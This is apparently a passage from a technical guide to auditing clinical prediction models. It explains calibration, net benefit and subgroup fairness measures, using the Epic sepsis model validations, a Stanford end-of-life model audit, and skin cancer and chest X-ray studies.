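**Moderate calibration** means that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the condition, and likewise for every other predicted risk. Auditors check this with a calibration plot, which plots observed rates against predicted risks. They can group patients by predicted risk and plot one point per group, or fit a smooth curve. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the smooth curve with a confidence band because it shows where a model overestimates or underestimates risk. They advise against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test.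 It only assesses whether the deviation could be due to chance, so a badly calibrated model can pass in a small sample, and one with a trivial error can fail in a very large sample.

**Strong calibration** requires predictions to be right for every patient profile, that is, every combination of the characteristics the model uses. Imagine 100 patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 10%. Fifty are recovering from surgery and have a true risk of 4%, and fifty have pneumonia and a true risk of 16%. About ten of the 100 will develop sepsis, so the plot looks perfect, but the prediction is wrong for every patient. No real model achieves strong calibration. A protocol can include separate plots for important patient groups, and some tests can find badly calibrated groups without a predefined list. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues,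 2025) uses a test that splits the audit cases in two. It trains new models on one part to identify where the predictions tend to be wrong, then uses the other part to check whether they are wrong there.

### The Brier score and expected calibration error

It is tempting to reduce all this to one number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where N is the number of patients:

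Brier score = Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)² ÷ N

With the two simplified scores of 45% and 5%, the sepsis alert has a Brier score of 0.0477. A perfect score is zero, but giving every patient a risk of 6% would also score close to zero, at 0.0564. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the alert's score to that of the constant guess, here about 0.15, where 0 means no better than the constant guess and 1 means perfect. The Brier score also mixes ranking with calibration, so a large calibration error may change it very little. If the alert gave the correct average risks of 36% and 2.7%, its Brier score would fall only to 0.0464. The Brier score is more useful for comparing two models on the same patients.

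Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The auditor sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and adds up the errors:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |mean predicted risk − observed rate|

With flagged and unflagged patients as the two bins, the alert's ECE is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.023, or about 0.03. On average, the predicted risk in a patient's bin differs from the observed rate by about three percentage points.

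The ECE depends on how patients are binned. Suppose the lower-scoring half of the flagged patients had a mean predicted risk of 25% and an observed rate of 30%, and the other half had 65% and 42%. In a single bin, the underestimate in the first half partly cancels the large overestimate in the second, leaving a gap of 9 points. In separate bins, the gaps average 14 points, and the total ECE rises to 0.035. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE. With one patient in each bin, even a model that correctly gave everyone a 6% risk would have an ECE of about 0.11, because each patient either has sepsis or doesn't.

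Expected calibration error (ECE) is often calculated with ten bins that hold equal numbers of patients. This would work poorly for the sepsis alert, since all 1,000 flagged patients would fall in the top bin, whether their score was 11% or 90%. A protocol that requires ECE must therefore specify the bins, and a vendor's ECE means little if the vendor doesn't state them. The integrated calibration index avoids bins by measuring the average distance from a smooth curve, but the result depends on how the auditor smooths. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) includes a newer measure, C*, which is the largest cumulative prediction error and needs no smoothing. None of these measures shows the direction of the error, so an audit that reports them still needs the plot.

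### Net benefit

A model can rank well and be well calibrated without being useful for a particular decision. Net benefit tests this by counting true positives and subtracting false positives at an exchange rate set by the threshold, t:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The exchange rate follows from what a threshold means. A hospital that acts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine needless checks to find one patient with sepsis, so each false alarm counts for one-ninth of a case found. For the alert:

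360 ÷ 10,000 − (640 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 9) = 0.036 − 0.0071 ≈ 0.029

This net benefit is equivalent to finding 289 of the 600 sepsis cases with no false alarms. The hospital should compare it with the net benefit of two policies that need no model, checking nobody and checking everyone. Checking nobody has a net benefit of 0. Checking everyone finds all 600 cases but adds 9,400 needless checks, for a net benefit of 0.06 − 0.94 ÷ 9, or about −0.044. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* recommends reporting the model's gain over the better of these two policies. Here that is checking nobody, so the gain is 0.029.

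Rearranging the formula shows that an alert beats checking nobody if the observed rate among flagged patients is above t, and beats checking everyone if the rate among unflagged patients is below t. With rates of 36% and 2.7%, the invented alert is worth using for any t between them. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains how to read net benefit through positive predictive value and calibration in this way.

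Clinicians rarely agree on one threshold. In discussions about ADNEX, doctors from several countries arrived at a range of 5% to 40%. A decision curve plots net benefit across such a range, which should come from medical judgement. Van Calster and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, because that treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally harmful.

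Poor calibration can lead a hospital to make more needless checks per sepsis case than it agreed to, without realizing it. If the correction from the two-score example also holds near the threshold, a hypothetical patient with a displayed risk of 10% has a true risk of about 6%. Among such patients, nurses would make nearly 16 needless checks for each sepsis case found, instead of the nine the hospital had agreed to.

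Net benefit gives every detected case equal value, even when doctors had already recognised the sepsis, and the basic formula doesn't account for how many patients the nurses have time to see. Statisticians disagree about whether it needs a confidence interval. Some argue that a hospital that has to choose should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference could be due to chance. But an auditor who can still collect more cases has a good reason to look at the uncertainty.

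### What happened to the Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released a sepsis model based on a type of logistic regression, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the development data. They judged the model once per hospital stay, using a sepsis definition based on the one in US hospital quality reporting. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's main results as an AUROC of 0.63 and, at an alert score of 6, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

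*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of this version. The lowest figure came from a study that counted only predictions made before treatment began, and the same study found 0.62 when it counted all predictions. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

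Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They set the threshold separately at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%.

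| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis rate in the test | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

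The new version did better at every site than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. But the sites differ far more than chance would explain. The AUROC's confidence interval is 0.81 to 0.83 in Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth, so a narrow interval at one hospital doesn't show how the model will perform at another. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could also get a very different sensitivity.

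On the developer's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because early scores without one are unreliable. If the researchers counted Michigan's excluded patients as missed, the model's sensitivity there would be about 42% instead of 60%.

Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the results in the table are for whole hospital stays. When the researchers instead tested whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within four hours, the positive predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case.

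Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham health system, so that the alerts could not influence treatment. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used to train it, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. Calibration was relatively poor. Under the training definition, the ECE was 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so the typical error was larger than the average risk. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and the model had a net benefit only at low thresholds, which are appropriate when false alarms do little harm.

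Neither study measured whether patients did better. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the first.

### Image classifiers and systems that only answer yes or no

An image classifier usually produces a number between 0 and 1, which is not necessarily a probability. Auditors can check it with the same plot and formulas. Dominique and colleagues tested the three leading models from a 2020 skin cancer competition, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.949. They applied the models without retraining to 603 images from a New York cancer centre, 95 of them showing melanoma. They found that such models often overestimate risk and are poorly calibrated on new datasets, despite ranking images well.

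Researchers often choose how many positive cases to include in an image test set. In the hip fracture detector's comparison with radiologists, for example, half the hips had fractures. Calibration measured on such a set doesn't show whether the scores would be calibrated in a clinic where fractures are less common. If a score of 90% matches the true risk when half the images are positive, the same score corresponds to a risk of only about 36% when 6% are positive, provided the images are otherwise similar. Auditors should therefore measure calibration on consecutive local cases. If the scores are miscalibrated, the developer can fit the logistic regression with b from above to a separate set of images and use it to convert scores into risks, which is called Platt scaling. This leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

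Some products show only "fracture" or "no fracture". Many of them compute a score internally, and the hospital should ask for it. Without the score, auditors have only the two-by-two table, from which they can report sensitivity, specificity, the two predictive values and net benefit, but they can't draw a calibration plot. An AUROC adds nothing, because with only two possible outputs it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes that measures tied to one threshold don't measure calibration. Auditors can still compare the observed fracture rate among positive results with any rate the vendor advertises.

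The protocol needs a separate module for systems that mark suspicious spots within an image. Nobody can count all the places where such a system correctly marked nothing, so specificity and the usual AUROC have no clear meaning.

### The minimum set of figures

A protocol can specify the same measures and formulas, listed below, for every system that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The hospital sets the range of thresholds and the pass marks before it sees the results. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition.

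| What to report | Invented sepsis alert (95% interval) | Possible with yes/no output only? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases, what counts as one case, and how the hospital defined the condition | 10,000 admissions, 600 with sepsis | Yes |
| Two-by-two table at the threshold in use | 360 true alerts, 640 false alerts, 240 missed, 8,760 correctly not flagged | Yes |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 60% (56–64%) and 93.2% (92.7–93.7%) | Yes |
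| Positive and negative predictive value | 36% (33–39%) and 97.3% (97.0–97.7%) | Yes |
| AUROC | Calculated from the individual scores | No |
| O:E ratio | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | No |
| Calibration plot with a confidence band | Predicted risks too high in both groups | No |
| Predicted risks, plotted separately for patients with and without the condition | Drawn from the individual scores | No |
| Net benefit at the chosen threshold and across the agreed range, against checking everyone and nobody | 0.029 at 10%, against −0.044 and 0 | Yes |

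## Comparing results between patient groups

The hypothetical sepsis alert finds 60% of sepsis cases overall. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 admissions fall into two groups, A and B, such as patients with private and public insurance. Sepsis is equally common in both groups, and the alert flags 10% of admissions in each.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
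| Sepsis cases | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 500 | 140 | 640 |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 50% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 6.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 37.5% | 30% | 36% |

The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the system flags, or 1 minus specificity. The system performs worse for group B on all three measures. If the alert worked as well for group B as for group A, it would find 75 of group B's 120 sepsis cases instead of 60. The overall figures are close to group A's because group A is four times as large.

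### Choosing the groups

Most audits start with demographic and social groups, such as age, sex, ethnicity, language and insurance. Some of these groups matter because health systems have treated them unequally, as with the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. Others matter for biological reasons. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* gives the example of dosing tools for blood thinners. Some tools that used genetic data worked well for people of European ancestry but missed important variants common in African Americans.

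Clinical and technical groups include disease subtypes, wards and scanner models. *One Size Fits None* (2025) tested a model that predicts whether a transplant will fail. The model did well overall but worse for older patients, women and people whose organ came from a deceased donor. An auditor who checked only legally protected characteristics would have missed the difference by donor type.

Auditors also need to compare groups defined by combinations of characteristics, because a system can treat groups equally on each characteristic alone and still fail for some combinations. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates this with a toy example, and the same could happen with a sepsis alert. Suppose the alert finds 80% of cases among younger women and older men but only 40% among younger men and older women, with 50 cases in each group. Its sensitivity is then 60% for women,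 men, younger patients and older patients.

Combining patient characteristics quickly multiplies the number of groups. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and three types of insurance make 30 combinations, so 600 sepsis cases would average only 20 per combination. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), which tests models that predict death in hospital, therefore reports the number of patients and deaths for every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

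Other groups are not identified in the records. In hidden stratification, a single label covers several kinds of case, and the system fails on one of them while its average performance stays high. In a well-known example described by Oakden-Rayner and others in 2020, a chest X-ray model detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUROC of 0.87, but the figure was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. The untreated patients most need a diagnosis. The researchers could see this gap only after someone had labelled the drains.

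Auditors can find groups in which a model performs poorly by reading through its errors, as the radiologist did in the hip fracture audit, or by using software. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes a method that searches the data for groups in which a risk model performs differently. A search through enough groupings will turn up one with poor results by chance, so auditors should confirm any group found this way on new cases.

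A protocol must also specify what each group is compared with. *One Size Fits None* compares each group with the full test set, which includes the group itself. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares it with all the other patients. For group B, the sensitivity gap is 10 points by the first method and 12.5 by the second. The two methods differ more for larger groups, and group A's gap is 2.5 points by the first and 12.5 by the second. Comparing each group with all other patients is better because the gap doesn't shrink when the group makes up more of the test set.

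### The measures to compare

A protocol can manage with a few of the many published fairness measures. A review by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, summarised in the trade report *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, found more than 60 in the literature. An early version of the review counted 18 designed for healthcare, only one of which measured clinical usefulness.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate come first, because they count the patients whom the system fails. The equalized odds difference combines them. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models by group, defines it as the larger of the two gaps:

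Equalized odds difference = max(|sensitivity in A − sensitivity in B|, |false-positive rate in A − false-positive rate in B|)

For the alert, this is 12.5 points, the larger of 12.5 and 0.8. Readers can't tell from that number alone whether the problem is missed cases or false alarms, or which group has it, so a report should always include the rates beside it.

A single ratio of observed to expected cases can hide differences in calibration between groups. With the simplified scores of 45% for flagged patients and 5% for everyone else, the alert predicts 720 sepsis cases in group A and 180 in group B, and the ratio is 0.67 in both. But among flagged patients, 37.5% of group A and 30% of group B had sepsis, so the displayed risk of 45% is 1.2 times the observed rate in group A and 1.5 times the rate in group B. Among unflagged patients, sepsis was more common in group B (3.3%) than in group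 A (2.5%). A separate calibration plot for each group would show these differences.

Summary measures of calibration can also make a model look worse in smaller groups. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance makes the observed rates differ a little from the predictions, especially in small groups, and the expected calibration error counts these differences as errors. With a quarter as many patients, group B would show roughly twice as much of this chance error as group A. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for comparing groups, describes measures that depend on sample size in this way as unsuitable for such comparisons. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) reports the same problem with the integrated calibration index and offers corrections. An auditor who wants a single calibration figure per group should use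 a corrected one.

AUROC by group is easy to misread. *KAISEN* calculates it within each group, so it measures only how well the model ranks patients against others in the same group. Nurses usually work from one list for the whole ward. If a model gives group A's sepsis patients a score of 40% and its other patients 20%, while the scores in group B are 15% and 5%, the AUROC is a perfect 1 in both groups. Yet every sepsis patient in group B ranks below every patient in group A, including the 7,520 who don't have sepsis. Auditors can detect this by comparing group B's sepsis patients with all patients who don't have sepsis, across both groups. In this example, group B's sepsis patients rank above only 20% of the patients without sepsis.

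The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common the outcome is, so it is poorly suited to comparing patient groups, just as it is to comparing hospitals. *One Size Fits None* found its most notable differences on this measure, and some of them may reflect different outcome rates rather than worse model performance.

### Equal calibration or equal error rates

When a condition is more common in one patient group than in another, a system generally cannot be equally well calibrated for both groups and also make errors at the same rates in both, though it seems natural to require both properties.

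In a hypothetical example, a model gives each of 100 older and 100 younger patients a score of either 60% or 10%, and flags those who score 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Score 60% (flagged) | 40 patients, 24 ill | 20 patients, 12 ill |
| Score 10% (not flagged) | 60 patients, 6 ill | 80 patients, 8 ill |
| Total ill | 30 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 24 of 30, 80% | 12 of 20, 60% |
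| False-positive rate | 16 of 70, 23% | 8 of 80, 10% |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but the model misses twice the share of ill patients in the younger group as in the older one. It gives more of the older patients a high score because more of them are ill, which raises both its sensitivity and its false-positive rate in that group.

Suppose the developer changes the model so that the younger group also has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 23%. The model flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and about 18 of the 80 healthy ones. Of the flagged younger patients, 47% are ill, compared with 60% of the flagged older patients, so a score of 60% is now wrong for the younger group.

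The conflict disappears if the condition is equally common in both groups or if the model predicts perfectly. A calibrated model that produces many different scores might also have equal error rates at one threshold by chance, but not at every threshold. Neher and Wolfson trace the general result to a 2016 proof by Kleinberg and others and conclude that the choice of measure depends on the clinical application and the type of disparity.

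A protocol should therefore not require every gap between groups to be zero. It can require auditors to report error rates, calibration and the outcome rate for each group, and to name the most important measure before they see the results. That choice depends on how staff use the output, as it did for the system as a whole. *KAISEN* and *Beyond Demographic Balance* report several measures separately rather than merging them into one fairness score.

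The incompatibility can also be used to excuse unequal results, so auditors should check whether it applies. In the invented hospital, 6% of patients in each group have sepsis, so different outcome rates cannot explain why the alert finds fewer cases in group B.

### Measures that groups cannot be added up to give

Some overall figures, such as the alert's sensitivity, are weighted averages of the group figures. Group A has 80% of the sepsis cases and group B has 20%, so the overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%. Statisticians call such measures collapsible. The term is common in research on treatment effects, and *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) explains that risk differences are collapsible there and odds ratios are not.

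| Measure | Is the overall value a weighted average of the groups? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Yes | Patients with the condition |
| Specificity, false-positive rate | Yes | Patients without the condition |
| Positive predictive value | Yes | Flagged patients |
| Accuracy, Brier score, net benefit | Yes | All patients |
| O:E ratio | Yes | Expected cases |
| AUROC | No | – |
| Expected calibration error | No | – |
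| Calibration intercept and slope | No | – |

AUROC is not collapsible because the overall figure also counts pairs of patients from different groups. In the example with perfect ranking inside both groups, the model puts 902,400 of the 5.64 million pairs in the wrong order, so the overall AUROC is 0.84. The overall AUROC can also be higher than the AUROC within every group. For example, a model that recognised only a patient's age group would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each age group, but a higher one overall if older patients had more sepsis.

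The overall expected calibration error can be smaller than the error in every group, because overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another within the same bin.

With a collapsible measure, auditors can combine results from several hospitals without sharing patient records and check whether the group results add up to the total. If the group results don't add up, some patients are missing. AUROC and calibration error are not collapsible, so auditors need the case-level results table and must report the overall and group values separately.

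### An audit of two models at Stanford

In 2021 and 2022, a team at Stanford audited two models that select patients for a conversation about the care they want near the end of life. One, the Epic End-of-Life Index, is a logistic regression with 46 inputs, and the other is an in-house model made of decision trees, with 13,189 inputs. The team could apply the same measures to both because it needed only the models' outputs, the labels and the patients' characteristics.

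Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care). A "no" counted as a positive label. The team compared groups by sex, age, ethnicity and race, and the combination of ethnicity, race and sex.

| Setting and model | Patients | Positive labels | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | O:E ratio |
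|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 68 | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Inpatient oncology, Epic | 150 | 105 | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Inpatient oncology, in-house | 114 | 79 | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 133 | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, in-house | 225 | 99 | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

The O:E ratios compare predicted deaths with clinicians' expectations, so they are less alarming than they look. The Epic model predicts death within 12 months, but clinicians were asked about two years, which probably explains part of the ratio of 4.1 in primary care.

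The team found no differences by sex alone. The clearest difference between groups was in oncology, among Hispanic or Latino patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other". The Epic model flagged 2 of the 22 whom clinicians had labelled positive (9%), compared with 27% of all positive patients. Of those 22, it flagged none of the 13 men and 2 of the 9 women (22%). The women's rate is close to the overall figure, so the group's low rate seems to come from the men. The clinicians had not given this group unusually many positive labels, and the O:E ratio was 6.9 for the group and 9.0 for the men.

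None of the 13 patients was flagged, so every bootstrap resample also contains no flagged patients and the bootstrap interval has zero width. An exact interval runs from 0% to about 25%, with its upper end only just below the overall 27%. The finding deserves a follow-up with more patients. It is also uncertain whether the model underestimated these men's risk or the clinicians overestimated it. The team leaned towards the first explanation because the clinicians' labels were consistent across groups, but could not confirm it without a true outcome.

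The in-house model also performed poorly for some patient groups. In hospital medicine it found only 17% of the positive patients aged 50 to 60. Its positive predictive value was 29% for Hispanic or Latino patients with race "Other", compared with 80% overall. The comparison between the models may favour the in-house one, because doctors in hospital medicine could see its flag when they answered the question, and one of the two oncologists sometimes consulted it for patients with rarer cancers.

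Missing data limited the audit more than the statistics did. When the team linked clinicians' labels to predictions and patient records in oncology and hospital medicine, it lost about a quarter of the labels for the Epic model and 44–45% for the in-house model. If the lost patients differed from the rest, the results could be too high or too low. Many smaller groups had fewer than ten patients for a given measure, and the team called those results inconclusive. It recommends printing fractions such as 2/22 beside every percentage.

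The audit took an average of 115 person-hours across the three settings and lasted eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, while the clinicians needed only nine to answer the question and record their responses. The team thought it could repeat the audit in 75 hours. All ten decision-makers who saw the results said that performance by group would affect whether they used a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to making such audits routine.

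### Skin cancer models and age

Dominique and colleagues show how much an audit can miss if it compares groups only by AUROC. They tested the winning model from the 2020 skin cancer competition on the competition's 10,982 test images, 261 of which showed melanoma. Its AUROC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men; by age, it was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients. Comparisons of women and men within each age group found no significant differences.

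The model failed the team's test for badly calibrated groups on both the competition images and the 603 images from New York. Apart from the predicted risk itself, age contributed most to the failure. But the team had set the tolerance to zero, so the test could reject a model for a deviation too small to matter to a patient. The result shows some age-related miscalibration, but not whether it is large enough to change treatment.

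The New York error rates are stronger evidence. At a threshold the team chose for high sensitivity, the model found 94% of melanomas in patients under 65 and 97% in older patients. But it flagged 127 of 275 harmless lesions (46%) in the younger group and 176 of 233 (76%) in the older group. The equalized odds difference is about 29 points, although the AUROCs, 0.853 and 0.833, are almost the same. Part of this gap is expected, because melanoma was twice as common among the older patients' images. If doctors follow the model, older patients with harmless moles are still much more likely to have a needless biopsy.

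The study could not show whether the models work on dark skin. Only 22 of the New York images came from patients with skin type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and three of those showed melanoma. All 603 images came from patients with types I to IV, so the two darkest types were absent.

### Chest X-rays and corrections at new hospitals

A study of chest X-rays made underdiagnosis a standard item in audits of image classifiers. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public X-ray collections and on a combination of them, and counted how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient who was ill. This happened more often to female, Black, Hispanic and younger patients and to those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were even higher for some overlapping groups, such as Hispanic women. Software extracted the labels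 from radiologists' reports, so the researchers could not detect illness that the radiologists had missed.

Developers have since tried to remove such gaps during training. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested several methods for doing this on X-rays from six collections and on skin and eye images. The methods reduced the gaps on data like the training data, but a model with small gaps at its original hospital did not reliably keep them small at a new one. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics often did better at new hospitals. A vendor's evidence that it has corrected a bias therefore can't replace comparing results between groups of the hospital's own patients.

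### Equal results at a worse level

A hospital could remove the sensitivity gap between groups A and B by raising group A's alert threshold until sensitivity fell to 50%. The alert would then miss another 60 sepsis cases, and nobody in group B would be better off. THIS Institute, a health research institute at the University of Cambridge, argues that attempts to make algorithms fair tend to have this effect in practice, worsening results for the groups where the algorithms worked well without improving them for the others.

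Calculating net benefit separately for each group reveals the loss. At the 10% threshold, the alert's net benefit is 0.031 in group A and 0.022 in group B. Missing 60 more cases in group A would reduce net benefit as much as adding 540 false alerts. The group has only 500 false alerts, so its net benefit would fall even if the change removed all of them.

THIS Institute proposes this subgroup net benefit as a measure of fairness. Net benefit depends on how common the condition is, so it should not be required to be equal across groups. A group with half as much sepsis would have a lower net benefit even if the alert worked just as well for it. It is more useful to check whether each group is better off with the system than without it. Group B is better off because its net benefit with the alert is positive, while checking nobody has a net benefit of zero and checking everyone has a negative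 one. Switching off the alert because of the gap between groups would therefore harm Group B, which the comparison was supposed to protect.

Improving one group's results doesn't always worsen another's. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added entire new data sources to the training data in two intensive care datasets and found no considerable trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy in the groups. An audit report should give each group's figures before and after a correction, so readers can tell whether a gap closed because the worse results improved.

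### Missing and unreliable race and ethnicity data

Comparisons by race and ethnicity depend on the accuracy of the hospital's records, which often differ from what patients say about themselves. The Stanford team cites poor agreement at one of the university's family medicine clinics and considers such data probably inaccurate unless shown otherwise.

Random errors in recording which group patients belong to usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose the hospital has recorded 24 of group B's 120 sepsis patients as group A, and 24 of group A's as group B. If these errors are unrelated to the alert, its sensitivity appears to be 61.9% in group A and 52.5% in group B. The gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 9.4, although the alert's output is the same for every patient. Non-random errors, such as those made when staff guess the ethnicity of patients too ill to answer, could distort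 the gap in either direction.

A protocol can require the hospital to state how it collected race and ethnicity data, preferably by asking patients, and to check a sample of records against patients' own answers. Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity should have their own row in the results. People who arrive unconscious or don't speak the local language may be less likely to have complete records, so leaving out patients with missing data could hide a group that the system serves badly.

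## How small a gap an audit can detect, and how to test the audit itself

When auditors compare patient groups and find no difference, the system may work equally well for all of them. But one group may have had too few cases to reveal a difference, or the auditors may have measured the wrong thing, such as AUROC when the problem was needless biopsies. *KAISEN* points out that the printed result looks the same in all three situations. Auditors therefore need to state the smallest gap they could have detected and have some evidence that their methods work.

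### The minimum detectable gap

The invented sepsis alert found 62.5% of the 480 sepsis cases in group A and 50% of the 120 cases in group B, a gap of 12.5 points. Two groups of this size would differ a little by chance even if the alert worked equally well for both. The standard error (SE) measures how much:

SE = √(s × (1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the overall sensitivity, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sepsis cases in the two groups. Patients without sepsis don't enter the formula. With s at 60%, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

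The observed gap of 12.5 points is 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. If the alert worked equally well for both groups, about 1.2% of audits this size would still show a gap at least that large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 22.4 points, so the true gap could be small or nearly twice the observed one.

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that an audit of a given size would probably find. By convention, "find" means a p-value below 0.05 and "probably" means 80% of the time. To get a p-value below 0.05, the auditors must observe a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, here 9.8 points. If the true gap were exactly 9.8 points, the observed gap would fall short of that about half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%:

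Minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

For the sepsis alert, the smallest gap the audit can reliably detect is 14 points. If the true gap is 12.5 points, an audit of this size has about a 70% chance of detecting it. If the true gap is 5 points, the chance is about 17%, and any gap the auditors did detect would measure at least 9.8 points, almost twice its true size.

The smallest detectable gap depends on the measure. The hospital has 9,400 admissions without sepsis, so the same audit could detect a gap of about 1.8 percentage points in the false-positive rate.

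Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases an audit needs. The table assumes two groups of equal size, a sensitivity of 60% and sepsis in 6% of admissions.

| True gap in sensitivity | Sepsis cases per group | Admissions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 94 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 376 | 6,300 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 25,000 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 157,000 |

Halving the gap an audit must detect quadruples the number of cases it needs. In the invented hospital, where group B makes up a fifth of admissions, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 78,000 admissions in total, or nearly eight years of data if the hospital has 10,000 a year. The vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Hospitals that use the same version of the model could instead combine their group counts.

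Showing that two groups get equally good results is harder than failing to find a difference. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a non-medical study of a detector tested on speech recordings, calls two groups equivalent only if the whole 99% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies within 2 points of zero. The hospital could take the same approach with a margin of 5 points for sensitivity, but this audit could not meet it, because even if the observed gap were zero, the 95% interval would run from −9.8 to 9.8 points.

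### Testing many groups at once

Suppose insurance was one of ten attributes the hospital tested. If the alert worked equally well for everyone and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value must be below 0.005, so the gap between groups A and B, whose p-value is 0.012, is no longer significant. The correction also raises the minimum detectable gap from 14 points to about 18.

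The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the groups that auditors flag, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calls the false flagging rate. The auditor ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015, and so on. The auditor flags the largest p-value that is within its limit and all those ranked before it. The insurance gap would be flagged if two other attributes had smaller p-values, because its limit would then be 0.015.

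Software that searches for unknown groups runs far more than ten tests, so the correction has to be part of the search. Neher and Wolfson do this with a tree. At each step, the software picks the characteristic with the strongest evidence that predicted and observed risks diverge, splits the patients on it, and repeats this in each part. It stops when no characteristic passes the corrected threshold. It calculates the p-values by shuffling the predictions and outcomes among patients 500 times to see what chance alone produces. In simulations, the method's false-positive rate was close to the intended level.

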